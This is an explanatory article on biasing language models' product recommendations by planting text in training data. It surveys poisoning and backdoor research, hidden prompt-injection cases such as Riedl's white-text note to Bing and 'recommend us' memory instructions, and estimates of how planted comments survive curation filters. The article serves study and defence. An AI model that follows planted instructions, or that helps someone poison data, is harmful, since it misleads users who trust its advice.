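# Manipulating training data to bias what language models recommend

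## What does it mean to bias a model's recommendations through its training data?

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models with extra training in answering questions. People ask them for advice, including what to buy. Someone who types "Which printer should I buy?" may get a short paragraph recommending an HP, with a reason or two.

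When an assistant recommends a product, the name can come from two places. One is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. They hold what the model learned in training from an enormous amount of text, including product reviews, forum arguments and manufacturers' own pages. The other is retrieval, in which the assistant runs a web search while the user waits and the model writes its answer from the pages that come back. Biasing a model's recommendations through its training data means influencing what the model learns. The manipulator puts text where a developer will later collect it, hoping that the finished model will favour a particular brand, source or opinion.

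OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses separate crawlers (programs that download web pages automatically) for training and search. GPTBot collects text that may go into training, and OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search answers. A site owner can allow either and block the other. If the owner allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so the same printer review can end up in both the training data and the search answers.

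An assistant that can search the web does not always do so. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 web search and asked it to recommend a brand, and then to pick one, in 42 categories from soda to cloud providers. It never searched. This was a spot check of one model with very short questions, and the model might well have searched if a question had mentioned a budget or this month's prices. But the result means that learned preferences still decide some recommendations when an assistant could have searched.

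### From a web page to an assistant

Suppose a blogger posts a review praising HP's printers. Before the review can affect what a model learns, a crawler has to download it. Many developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists Common Crawl as the source of most of the model's pretraining text.

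Data curation then discards most of the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. Extraction software strips out menus and other clutter. Simple rules then discard documents with blocklisted addresses, odd lengths, too many symbols or too much repetition. A classifier drops pages in the wrong language, another scores the writing for quality, and a further step removes duplicates. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, the simple rules alone remove 76% of the pool. These filters keep or reject whole documents and were not designed to catch manipulation, so a planted sentence on an otherwise respectable page tends to be kept or rejected along with the page.

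The text that survives goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Software splits it into tokens, which are somewhat shorter than an English word on average. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. This repeats across trillions of tokens. If HP keeps appearing in sentences about reliable printers, the model becomes more likely to continue "The most reliable printer is" with "HP". The blogger's post changes the weights slightly, as does the other text about printers in the training data. The model doesn't store a separate entry recording that HP makes good printers, or a list of reviews to consult.

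The result is a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Developers turn it into a useful assistant through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it on example questions with good answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train it on pairs of answers, one marked as better, to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Often another model marks the answers. For Tulu 3, a second open model from the Allen Institute, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of 22 models, and the top-rated answer was marked as better. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for those that score well.

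Pretraining is an outsider's best opportunity to plant a preference. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that companies often check their post-training data by hand, while pretraining sets are too big for anyone to read. But the planted preference then has to survive post-training, which may shift the model's choices in a different direction. Parikh found that DPO changes brand choices even when the answer pairs contain almost no brands.

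### Poisoning with and without a trigger

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines poisoning attacks as adversarial attacks during the training stage. It dates the first known one to 2006, when the target was software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. The term also covers tampering with the model itself. Someone with only a website cannot do that, but they can attempt data poisoning, which means placing text in the training data to change how the trained model behaves.

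The usual measure of a manipulator's effort is the poison rate, the share of all training tokens that the manipulator supplies. Zhang and colleagues mostly used a rate of 0.1%, which means supplying a billion tokens, the equivalent of several thousand novels, for every trillion tokens of training text. At 0.001%, the lowest rate that Graf and colleagues tested, the manipulator must supply ten million. Both teams assumed an attacker with no control over post-training, and Zhang and colleagues also assumed that the attacker can't choose when in training the planted documents appear. A marketing agency with many web pages would face both limits.

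Much of the research on poisoning concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular string, called the trigger. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used "Joe Biden" as one trigger phrase, and their poisoned model struggled to classify, summarize, edit or translate text that mentioned the name. They planted their examples in fine-tuning data, which for some models includes submissions from users, so outsiders can sometimes tamper with post-training too.

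A trigger is useful to an attacker who will be sending the prompts, or who wants the behaviour to stay hidden. Zhang and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish, and without the trigger the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones. A trigger doesn't help a printer company, because its customers won't type a secret string before asking what to buy. The company needs the preference to appear in response to ordinary questions from strangers, however those questions are worded.

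Zhang and colleagues call this kind of attack belief manipulation. Their examples are a model that always presents HP printers as superior to Epson's and one that presents the Yangtze as longer than the Nile. They describe the change as global because it can reach any user who asks about the topic. But it affects only that topic, so a model that favors HP may still be accurate about rivers and vaccines. The closest category in NIST's scheme is targeted poisoning, which changes a model's output on a small set of cases and leaves the rest unchanged.

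Because the bias needs no trigger, the developer can find it by asking the same question a customer would. But a recommendation of HP over Epson is much weaker evidence of a problem than gibberish would be, since plenty of honest reviewers would recommend HP too. Even a small change can be worth money. Suppose poisoning raised the share of printer answers that name HP from 40% to 45%. Of every million people who asked, 50,000 more would get an answer naming HP, and none of them would have reason to be suspicious.

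Researchers have planted preferences between brands in this way and measured the result, usually by comparing probabilities. In the HP case, the test is whether the model assigns a higher probability to "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" or to the same sentence with the names swapped. This is a sensible way to detect a shift, and the experimental papers generally count such a shift as "success". It is a weaker result than an assistant suggesting HP when somebody asks for a printer without mentioning HP.

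### How the manipulator's position differs from search engine optimization

Biasing a model's recommendations through its training data resembles search engine optimization (SEO), the industry that shapes web pages to rank higher in search results. *It's the End of the Web as We Know It* (Donath and Schneier, 2024) describes SEO as a long contest between Google and spammers. Google cannot judge quality directly, so it uses proxies such as keywords and incoming links. Spammers hid keywords in their pages. Google then introduced PageRank, which scores a page by the number and quality of the sites that link to it, and spammers responded by building link farms and filling comment sections with links.

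Curation of training data also relies on proxies. According to Graf and colleagues, developers typically train their quality classifiers on signals such as resemblance to Wikipedia or educational value. But curation only determines whether a page is included, without ranking it for a particular query. Each included page is then one piece of evidence among all those on the subject. One more page about printers should count for very little, because the web already holds a vast number of opinions on them, but a handful of pages about a product that almost nobody has written about could make up most of the model's training data about it.

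Search also gives quick feedback. An SEO consultant can change a headline and check the page's ranking two days later. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quotes a journalist who published a fake ranking of tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, and found ChatGPT and Google's AI products repeating it less than 24 hours later. Although the post's title refers to training data, the assistants had almost certainly looked the page up, because a day is far too short for a company to crawl a page, train a new model on it and release the result. Someone trying to influence what a model learns must wait for a later model with a later knowledge cutoff (the date after which its training data contains little or nothing), and may be able to check the result only once per model release. In the spring of 2023, ChatGPT's training data still ended in 2021.

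A search engine shows its sources, so a shopper can notice that a favourable comparison of printers is on HP's own website. Answers from retrieval often include links too. A preference learned in training has no source to link to, and Donath and Schneier complained that models frequently summarize without pointing to sources. This helps conceal the manipulator, but it also makes it hard for whoever paid for the manipulation to tell whether it worked. If the next model does favour HP, the agency has no easy way to show that its own pages were the cause, and it gets no visitors from the answer.

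Biased training data can be harder to clean up than search spam. A search company that discovers a spam page can demote or drop it. A model developer can delete the page from the next training dataset, but the existing model has already learned from it, and Graf and colleagues warn that a remedy may require retraining from scratch. A developer who knows about the bias can instead use further post-training to push the model in the other direction, which takes less work. But developers seem to have little reason to look for a mild preference between two printer brands.

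### Where the idea came from

*The poisoning of ChatGPT*, a 2023 essay by the writer Baldur Bjarnason on Out of the Software Crisis, is an early statement of the commercial motive. After reading the security research on poisoning, Bjarnason concluded that the SEO trade's less scrupulous members would find it irresistible, because a few hundred pages, perhaps a few dozen, might be enough to capture a whole keyword. Bjarnason wrote elsewhere that OpenAI's protection at the time seemed to be "staleness", because a dataset that ended in 2021 could not contain attacks written later. The essay warned against relying on this because OpenAI had been fine-tuning its models on users' prompts until shortly before, which offered another way in, and would eventually have to update the dataset. Schneier on Security's *On the Poisoning of LLMs* quoted the argument in May 2023 and gave it a wider audience.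 Bjarnason had no case of a poisoned ChatGPT to report, but complained that OpenAI's secrecy made it impossible for outsiders to know whether the model had been poisoned.

In their April 2024 essay, Donath and Schneier predicted an industry of "large-language-model optimization", in which companies would hire consultants to get their brands into chatbots' answers and politicians would do the same for their agendas. Their example was the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who in 2023 added white text on a white background to a personal web page, telling Bing to mention that he was a time travel expert. Bing's chatbot soon did. The version on Schneier's blog, *The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization* (2024), calls this manipulation of training data, but it looks much more like retrieval, because the note was addressed to Bing, worked quickly and later stopped working.

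The label has continued to broaden. In 2026, Microsoft reported that 31 companies had hidden "recommend us" instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant them in an assistant's saved memory of a user. Schneier on Security's *Manipulating AI Summarization Features* (2026) called this another example of the same optimization. That reasonably describes the motive, but the method involves no training, so its success is not evidence that the slower method of manipulating training data works.

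Some writers have begun openly trying to get their work into training data. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *You Should Write More Online*, argues that much of the value of writing now lies in getting text into language models, and would pay to guarantee that Gwern.net is in the training sets. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Gwern, why should you write?* (2024) repeated the remark. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *If You Are Reading This, AI, Please Be Kind* (2025), advised anyone who posts online to consider AIs part of the audience. The blogger Sean Goedecke wanted a "foothold in the training data" as early as possible. By 2025, according to The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, public relations people were adapting press releases for chatbots by using plenty of headings and a clear structure.

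In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, Scott Alexander argues that writing a good argument for atheism probably wouldn't make future models more atheist, because companies will train their assistants to be neutral on religion whatever the text says, and because one essay adds very little to what has already been written. Both points are good ones for religion, but they apply poorly to products such as printers. No company has much reason to enforce neutrality between HP and Epson, and there is far less earlier writing about a new or obscure product.

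### Publicity and fabrication in the same channel

Gwern's *Writing for LLMs So They Listen* mostly gives writers mundane advice, such as keeping pages easy to download, putting text in plain HTML and avoiding login walls. It warns against tricks and explicit manipulation, arguing that models will increasingly detect them. It also says that writers who tell the truth need not tell all of it, and may write as the person they would like to be, advice a marketing department could also follow.

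The same web crawlers collect text from an engineer who documents a printer accurately, a manufacturer that publishes only its flattering test results and an agency that invents customers. Curation may sort these texts by polish or length, but it doesn't check whether the customers exist. One of the planted texts that Graf and colleagues wrote for their experiments praises Citroën over Renault for its suspension and plush interiors, which a motoring journalist might write in good faith. Zhang and colleagues expected most filters to let such passages through because they are ordinary English prose without the defects that filters target.

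It is therefore unclear exactly what counts as "poisoning". NIST's definition requires an adversary, and Gwern, who announces the plan and signs the work, hardly qualifies. Yet the working definition of data poisoning, text placed to change how a model behaves, fits Gwern's essays about as well as it fits the fake reviews. The essays and reviews differ in whether their claims are true and whether the author admits to the purpose, but pretraining uses only the text.

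## Where do a model's recommendations come from in the first place?

How often a brand appears in a model's training data predicts fairly well which brand the model gives when someone asks it to name one, but much less well which brand it recommends. A manipulator may therefore need more than a large number of pages that mention the brand.

### Naming a brand and recommending one

In the autumn of 2026, Parikh asked 102 models from every major lab short questions about 42 categories. For running shoes, the models had to name a brand, choose one and recommend one in separate questions, each time answering with a single name. In a longer exchange, the model first recommended brands freely and then had to answer "Which one would you pick?" For each category, Parikh compared the most common answer across all the models with the brand they most often named.

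| Question | Categories (of 42) where the most common brand differs from the named brand | Answers that match the brand the same model usually names |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 0 | 89% |
| Choose | 6 | 73% |
| Recommend | 16 | 57% |
| Recommend, then pick | 26 | 31% |

Models name market leaders but pick other brands when asked for a judgment. They name Nike, Chrome, WhatsApp, Delta and Walmart, but pick Brooks, Firefox, Signal, Singapore Airlines and Aldi, respectively. Most of the picked brands are smaller and have a specialist following, though a few are premium names such as Hermès. The models also tend to switch to the same brand. For each judgment question, the most common brand accounts for between 60% and 69% of the answers.

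The market leader usually still makes the model's list of recommendations, but its fame does little to get it picked from that list. In the longer exchange, the brand a model would normally name was on its list 83% of the time. When the brand was on the list, the model picked it 37% of the time, compared with 30% for a random draw from the list.

Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, found a similar gap using requests from Reddit. They had Meta's Llama-70B list up to 40 plausible laptops for each request. The list included a laptop that Reddit users had mentioned in their replies in 95.5% of cases, but the model then picked such a laptop only 47% of the time. Its other picks aren't necessarily bad advice, since a mention on Reddit can be a complaint. But an agency that counts how often its client's brand appears in answers will overestimate how often the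 model picks it.

Models favour their own lab's assistant. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of answers, while other labs' models named it in 15%. This preference doesn't seem to extend to a company's other products, because Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome less often than other labs' models did.

In Parikh's spot check, Claude Opus 5.5 had web search available but never used it, and it gave much the same answers as the other models. It abandoned the named brand in 25 of the 26 categories where the other models did, and agreed with them in 14 of the remaining 16. But real shopping questions may trigger searches much more often. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 90 prompts from real users and found that 78.3% of the commercial ones triggered web searches, compared with 3.6% of the informational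 ones. Both samples are small.

### Which stage of training changes the pick?

The Allen Institute releases a copy of its open models after each stage of training, which allowed Parikh to look for the stage at which Nike gives way to Brooks. The tests used Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Tulu 3 8B. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of weights.)

A base model can't answer a request for advice, but it can complete a sentence that gives some. Tulu's base model completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts. When the sentence began "A well-known web browser is", the model chose Chrome half the time. So it had already learned during pretraining to associate Firefox with recommendations and Chrome with being well known. This would make sense if people who recommend a browser online are disproportionately people who have switched away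 from the default. In the 16 categories where the brand the models recommended differed from the brand they named, advice phrasing made the recommended brand more likely in only 7 to 10, depending on the base model.

To compare the stages, Parikh gave every version of each model the same kind of list, made up of the brand that models usually name, the one they usually pick and a third brand, and again asked "Which one would you pick?" Parikh started the reply with "I'd pick" and recorded the probability that the model assigned to each brand, rather than collecting written answers. Each list appeared in both orders because base models favour the brand that comes first.

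After SFT, the balance between the named and picked brands was close to that in the base model. DPO then moved it toward the picked brand by 24 percentage points in Olmo 3 7B, 16 in Olmo 3.1 32B and 11 in Tulu 3 8B. Reinforcement learning changed it little after that. When Parikh replaced the fixed lists with recommendations the models had written themselves, the DPO effect shrank to 14 points in both Olmo models and 9 in Tulu.

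The DPO data contains few answers recommending Brooks or Firefox, so such answers probably don't explain why the models pick those brands. Parikh searched 260,000 of Olmo 3's answer pairs for requests for advice in the 26 categories where the pick differs from the named brand. The picked brand came first in three of the answers marked as better and one of those marked as worse. Tulu's data had about as few examples. The shift also extends well beyond brands, to choices the Allen Institute presumably wasn't trying to influence. When Olmo 3 7B was asked to choose a sauce, its probability for pesto rose from 5% in the base model to 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%.

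DPO tended to raise brands that were less obvious to the base model, but the correlations were weak, between -0.14 and -0.23. In the 16 categories where the models stay with the market's default brand, DPO did not reduce that brand's share, so it does not simply penalize famous names.

Olmo 3 7B, the model with the largest DPO effect, is an exception. Measured by probabilities, the picked brand's share rose from 37% to 51% at DPO, but when Parikh let the model write out its answers for the same lists, the share rose only from 34% to 36% at DPO, then to 42% after reinforcement learning. The discrepancy matters because customers receive written answers. In the other two models, the two measures agreed to within a few points. Olmo 3.1 32B also complicates the pattern, because its direct answers to "Can you recommend…" had already shifted at SFT, although its picks from a list had not.

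The three models also come from one lab and share much of their training recipe. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning shows a similar overall change, from 58% to 79%, but Nvidia released only the base and finished models, so it's impossible to tell which training stage caused it. The switch from Nike to Brooks is well established, at least for short questions that include no budget or personal needs. The evidence that DPO causes the switch is good but much narrower.

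### Do judge models pass on their taste?

If the answer pairs contain almost no brands, something else about them must be changing the picks. Parikh suspects the cause is the preferences of the models that judge which answers are better. Tulu 3 allows a direct test because a single model, GPT-4o, rated its answers. Where GPT-4o and Tulu's base model favoured different brands, DPO moved Tulu's pick toward GPT-4o's brand by 8 points, with a 90% interval from 2 to 14.

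This is weak support. Parikh had to query the current GPT-4o instead of the 2024 version that rated Tulu's data. GPT-4o probably shares many of its favourites with the other models, so a move toward its favourites is hard to distinguish from a move toward those the models have in common. The nearest equivalent test, on Olmo, found no clear effect. Half of Olmo 3's pairs simply mark an answer from the model Qwen 3 32B as better than one from a much smaller model. DPO moved the two Olmo models' picks by -4 and +3 points relative to Qwen's favourites, and neither change was distinguishable from zero.

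*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that such a transfer is possible. The researchers had a small model write sequences of numbers, and a second copy of the model, told to love a particular animal, acted as the judge. They marked a sequence as better if that instruction made the judge more likely to produce it. After training on the resulting pairs, the first model was more likely to choose that animal as its favourite, although no sequence mentioned an animal. The effect was clear for cats and lions and weaker for pandas. The researchers made the labels by comparing the judge's exact probabilities, which can reveal differences too small to show in an ordinary written verdict.

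Ordinary preference data can have hidden effects too. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), DPO on a deliberately selected subset of preference pairs strengthened a chosen trait in five models, including Olmo 3 7B, more than DPO on random pairs. But neither experiment shows that an ordinary judge, with no instructions about brands, taught models to prefer Brooks.

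The judge's standard also comes partly from pretraining. Developers build reward models, which score answers during post-training, from existing language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Two of them, one from each base, had been trained by the same developer on the same preference data. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest and the Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues traced this kind of difference back to the pretrained models. Text from the web can therefore influence a recommendation twice, through the model that gives it and through the model that judged its training answers. However, the study concerned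 broad values, and preferences about printers may not carry over in the same way.

### How much do mentions matter?

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, measured how closely a model's judgments of popularity match how often things are mentioned in its training text. They counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens of Olmo's training text. They then repeatedly asked Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B which of two of these was more popular. The correlation between the mention counts and the models' popularity rankings was 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For products alone, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.72.

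Those figures somewhat overstate how well the models' judgments track frequency. For each type, the researchers took the 200 most-mentioned and the 200 least-mentioned items from a sample of 5,000, and well-known items are easy to tell from obscure ones. Among the most-mentioned products alone, the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.43. Among the least-mentioned products they were 0.54 and 0.48, so the models' judgments reflected differences in frequency even between products that hardly anyone writes about. That would help a manipulator with an obscure product. But popularity is much closer to what Parikh's "name" question measures than to a recommendation.

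Studies of recommendations have mostly had to use substitutes for the training text. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models, with search turned off, for up to five brands in each of five categories, repeating each question 40 times per model. Some household names never appeared, including Black+Decker for drills, Braun for coffee makers and L.L.Bean for hiking jackets. A commercial measure of how readily consumers think of a brand had little relation to how prominently the models recommended it. The best predictor was the brand's Google search volume (correlation 0.63), followed by the amount of online conversation about it.

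Both of those probably track how much people write about a brand, but a good drill could attract searches and recommendations without either causing the other. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) found that bigger companies tended to appear more often in answers, in a sample of 50 brands. Żatuchin works for a company in the AI visibility business, and the study did not measure training text either. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT and Gemini markedly favour American brands and places, while the Chinese model DeepSeek is more balanced. It also did not measure training text. A surplus of American text would explain the American models' preference, but so might their post-training.

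What people write about a product matters as well as how much they write. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) had eight models choose between pairs of films. Depending on the model, they chose critically acclaimed films that had not been box-office hits over hits without critical acclaim in 66% to 88% of match-ups, although the typical hit had about twelve times as many votes on IMDb. Jee and Shaw used the number of votes as a stand-in for how much people had written about each film. Adding it to their statistical model explained another 10.5% of the variation in the models' preferences, and adding the films' average ratings explained a further 13.5%.

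It is unclear how far this applies to recommendations. When Jee and Shaw asked the models which film they would recommend to a general audience, the rankings correlated at only about 0.3 with the rankings by preference. Rankings from different wordings of the preference question had correlated with each other at about 0.85.

### A real brand against nine invented ones

*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested an extreme difference in how often brands are mentioned. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash were given lists of ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings, review counts and ingredients. One product was from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names that the models didn't recognize. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, compared with about 10% expected from random choice. A smaller test with USB cables and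 batteries gave the same result for Anker and Duracell.

This apparent dominance fell sharply when an invented brand had even a slight advantage. Chu and Hou estimated that an invented brand would win half of one-on-one comparisons if it had an extra 0.075 stars, a 7.3% discount or 1.6 times as many reviews. These figures are averages over models that behaved quite differently. At the smallest rating advantage they tested, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude.

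Marketing language could replace a real advantage. With identical specifications, an invented brand that claimed backing from dermatologists and a clinical trial beat the real brand 73% of the time, while one that claimed to be in short supply won only 12% of the time. The benefit depended on other brands not making similar claims. On the ten-product lists, the real brand's share of recommendations fell to 20% when one invented brand made such claims, but recovered to 94% when all nine did. These claims were in the prompt, so the results show what can outweigh the familiarity a model learns in training, but they don't show how to create that familiarity.

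Chu and Hou describe the brand name as a tiebreaker, and in their experiments it explained only 1.2% of the variation in rankings. That figure would be misleading for ordinary use. Someone who asks "Which printer should I buy?" gives no specifications, so unless the assistant searches, the recommendation depends entirely on what the model has learned. Chu and Hou acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the effect of how often the name CeraVe appeared in the training data from the effect of what was written about it. The experiment also doesn't show how many mentions a small but real brand would need before a model stopped treating it as unknown.

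### What would a manipulator have to change?

A brand that almost nobody has written about needs mentions first, because a model can't list a brand it has never encountered. More mentions would probably achieve little for a well-known brand like HP, because models already list it and more fame would mainly strengthen its position as the brand they name.

A manipulator could instead try to associate the brand with advice, especially with the words customers use when they ask for it. Malthouse and colleagues ran a further test on Craftsman drills and L.L.Bean jackets, neither of which had ever appeared when the prompt gave only the category. When the prompts described realistic customers and their needs, Craftsman appeared in 35% of the lists and L.L.Bean in 5%. When the prompts borrowed language from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81% and 89%. That language may nearly identify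 the brand by itself. Still, the models had evidently learned what these brands stand for, but often didn't list them when the prompts used ordinary customers' wording. More marketing copy in the company's own phrases might therefore not help much. Text in which people with a particular need recommend the brand seems more promising, if the association survives post-training.

The standard developers use to judge answers would be the most powerful thing to change, since it appears to affect recommendations for products as different as sauces and browsers. It is also the hardest for an outsider to change, because the developer chooses the judge model and the answer pairs, and shifting the judge's general preferences through web text would presumably take far more than a few pages about printers. An outsider could more easily present a brand as the kind that models already favour, such as a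 specialist's choice or good value for money. Parikh similarly concludes that a recommendation depends less on what a model has learned about a brand than on whether the brand fits these preferences. If printers follow the same pattern as browsers and running shoes, DPO would push the model's recommendation away from a market leader like HP, even if a campaign to promote HP in the pretraining data had succeeded.

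## Can an outsider get text into the training data?

An outsider can get text into a training set, but most of what they write won't reach it, and they will rarely find out which pieces did. Graf and colleagues estimate that a comment on someone else's web page has about a 4% chance of reaching a training set built like Olmo 3's. Earlier poisoning researchers mostly skipped this step, either mixing planted text directly into the training data or focusing on a few well-known sources such as Wikipedia.

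### From a comment box to a training set

Graf and colleagues chose comments because they let people add text to pages they don't own. Suppose that somebody writes, under a blogger's article about working from home, that HP's printers use less ink than Epson's. For that sentence to reach a model, the page has to accept comments, the comment has to be in the text that software extracts from the crawled page, and curation has to keep the page. The researchers' method, HalfLife, multiplies the probabilities of these three events (the vertical bar means "given that"):

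P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment captured | page takes comments) × P(page kept | comment captured)

To estimate the first probability, they searched 181,857 pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. To estimate the second, they replaced real comments in the archived pages with planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words per pair. The text extraction software that Olmo 3's developers used kept 71.9% of the planted comments. They then ran the extracted text through Olmo 3's filters.

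| Step | Share that gets through | Share of all crawled pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English test | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together keep 5.5% of the pages that reach them, so the full calculation is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. A further filter for duplicate documents made no difference.

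More than half of the pages that passed the simple rules then failed the English test. Someone who comments in English on English pages would avoid most of that loss. If the other rates are the same for English pages, such a comment would have about a 10% chance of getting into the training data.

The planted text made little difference to whether a page passed the filters. With it, 5.5% of the pages passed, compared with 7.2% with their original comments, a difference Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. Whether the HP comment gets through therefore depends mostly on the article above it.

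### A percentage of what?

The 0.13% figure is the chance for a page drawn at random from the crawl, but 96.6% of those pages have no comments, and a manipulator would ignore them. A comment already on a page meets the first condition, so its chance of reaching the training set is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%.

Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset used to pretrain Olmo 3. They conclude that comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia contains. But a manipulator would have to comment on every page that allows it, which nobody could do, and a 38-word comment is a small part of most pages. However, the comparison also understates the reach of comments, because the 0.13% is measured before filtering and the 0.067% after it. Olmo 3's simple filtering rules discard about three quarters of the pool, so the affected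 pages would make up more than half a percent of the finished dataset.

How many comments a manipulator needs depends on the goal. Another study found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. At the 4% rate, getting 250 comments into the training set would take about 6,300 comments that stay online. (Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages, but their calculation includes attempts on pages without comments.)

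Shifting a preference between brands may take far more comments. The lowest poison rate in Graf and colleagues' training experiment was 0.001%. For each trillion tokens of training text, that rate would require 200,000 comments of about 50 tokens each in the dataset, and about five million on the web. Lower rates, which the experiment didn't test, might still have some effect. But a marketing agency could place several thousand comments much more easily than several million.

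An outsider would need to plant less text in a language that is less common online. Graf and colleagues point out that planted text could more easily make up a large share of everything written in such a language, which leaves developers of non-English models more exposed.

### Ads, rewriting and rewording

According to HalfLife, a printer company has almost no chance of getting its message into the training data by buying ads, even though ad networks can put that message on thousands of sites without asking each owner. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text ads. In 92.9% of the slots there was only an empty placeholder. Ads load when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl saves pages without running them.

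Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages again in a full browser. Most ad slots now filled, but 75.9% of the ad units were frames from another site, whose contents the surrounding page cannot read. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but all of it was either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code, rather than text from advertisers.

The study covered only ads that networks place automatically, not sponsored articles, affiliate links or ads that a site's owner places directly. A crawler may collect a sponsored article about HP's printers just as it would any other article, so a company might still be able to pay to get text into the training data, even though banner ads failed.

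Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested what this does to planted text by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase between 257 and 310 documents for each type of attack, in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, a trigger string in 6.7%, and a plain claim that one brand is better than another in 65.3%. A paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning, which includes the claim, whereas a backdoor usually depends on an exact string. All the documents had already passed the filters, so if a developer rewrote everything this way, a brand comment's chance of getting through would fall from about 4% to 2.6%.

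The researchers had GPT-4.1 write comments containing false claims and revise them over several rounds, with feedback on which had passed the pipeline. The revisions did not significantly improve survival, which fits the finding that the surrounding page matters more than the comment. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. Its page scored almost 300 times the quality threshold.

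### Does the estimate hold outside the simulation?

Graf and colleagues did not post on any real website, because that could have harmed the site or its users. Instead, they put the planted text where real comments had been, and those comments had already got past any moderators and spam filters the sites had. The 4% chance therefore applies only to comments that stay up. Many comments praising HP under an unrelated article would presumably be blocked or removed.

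Some sites also require an account. In the researchers' count of comment systems in Common Crawl, 84,429 of 372,883 pages (23%) let people comment without one. Registering once is easy, but registering on thousands of sites would slow a campaign down.

The simulation may also have left out a defence against repetition. Its duplicate filter compared whole documents, so it would not catch one comment shared by a blog post and a news story. But *SwaFlow* (2026), a paper whose models train on Dolma 3, reports that repeated passages within documents are also marked for removal in the dataset's web portion, which affects 14.3% of documents. This step could catch a comment pasted word for word on many pages, depending on how long a passage must be to count.

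The choice of pipeline is a bigger uncertainty, since the HalfLife figures come only from Olmo 3's. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reproduced FineWeb, C4 and DCLM, three other public pipelines for turning Common Crawl into training data. They tested the pipelines on ordinary crawled pages, real technical documentation, and the output of Poison Fountain, a service built to sabotage AI training by supplying crawlers with fluent technical writing full of deliberate errors.

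| Text | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 | Kept by DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crawled pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |

An ordinary page was dozens of times more likely to survive C4's filtering than DCLM's. DCLM is strict partly because, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, it applies other filters first and then keeps only the top 10% of the remaining pages by quality score. Olmo 2 took its web pages from DCLM, so a planted comment was probably much less likely to reach Olmo 2's training data than Olmo 3's.

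None of the pipelines rejected Poison Fountain's text for being wrong, although human annotators found defects in 69.6% of a sample, including a report on a baseball game played by the nonexistent Fort Worth Astros. Filters that don't detect an invented team are unlikely to remove an exaggerated claim about ink. Most of the rejected documents failed a rule that most words must contain a letter, and the same rule removed an even larger share of the real documentation. Poison Fountain's text passed the FineWeb and C4 filters more often than ordinary pages did, mainly because only 28.1% of the ordinary pages were in English.

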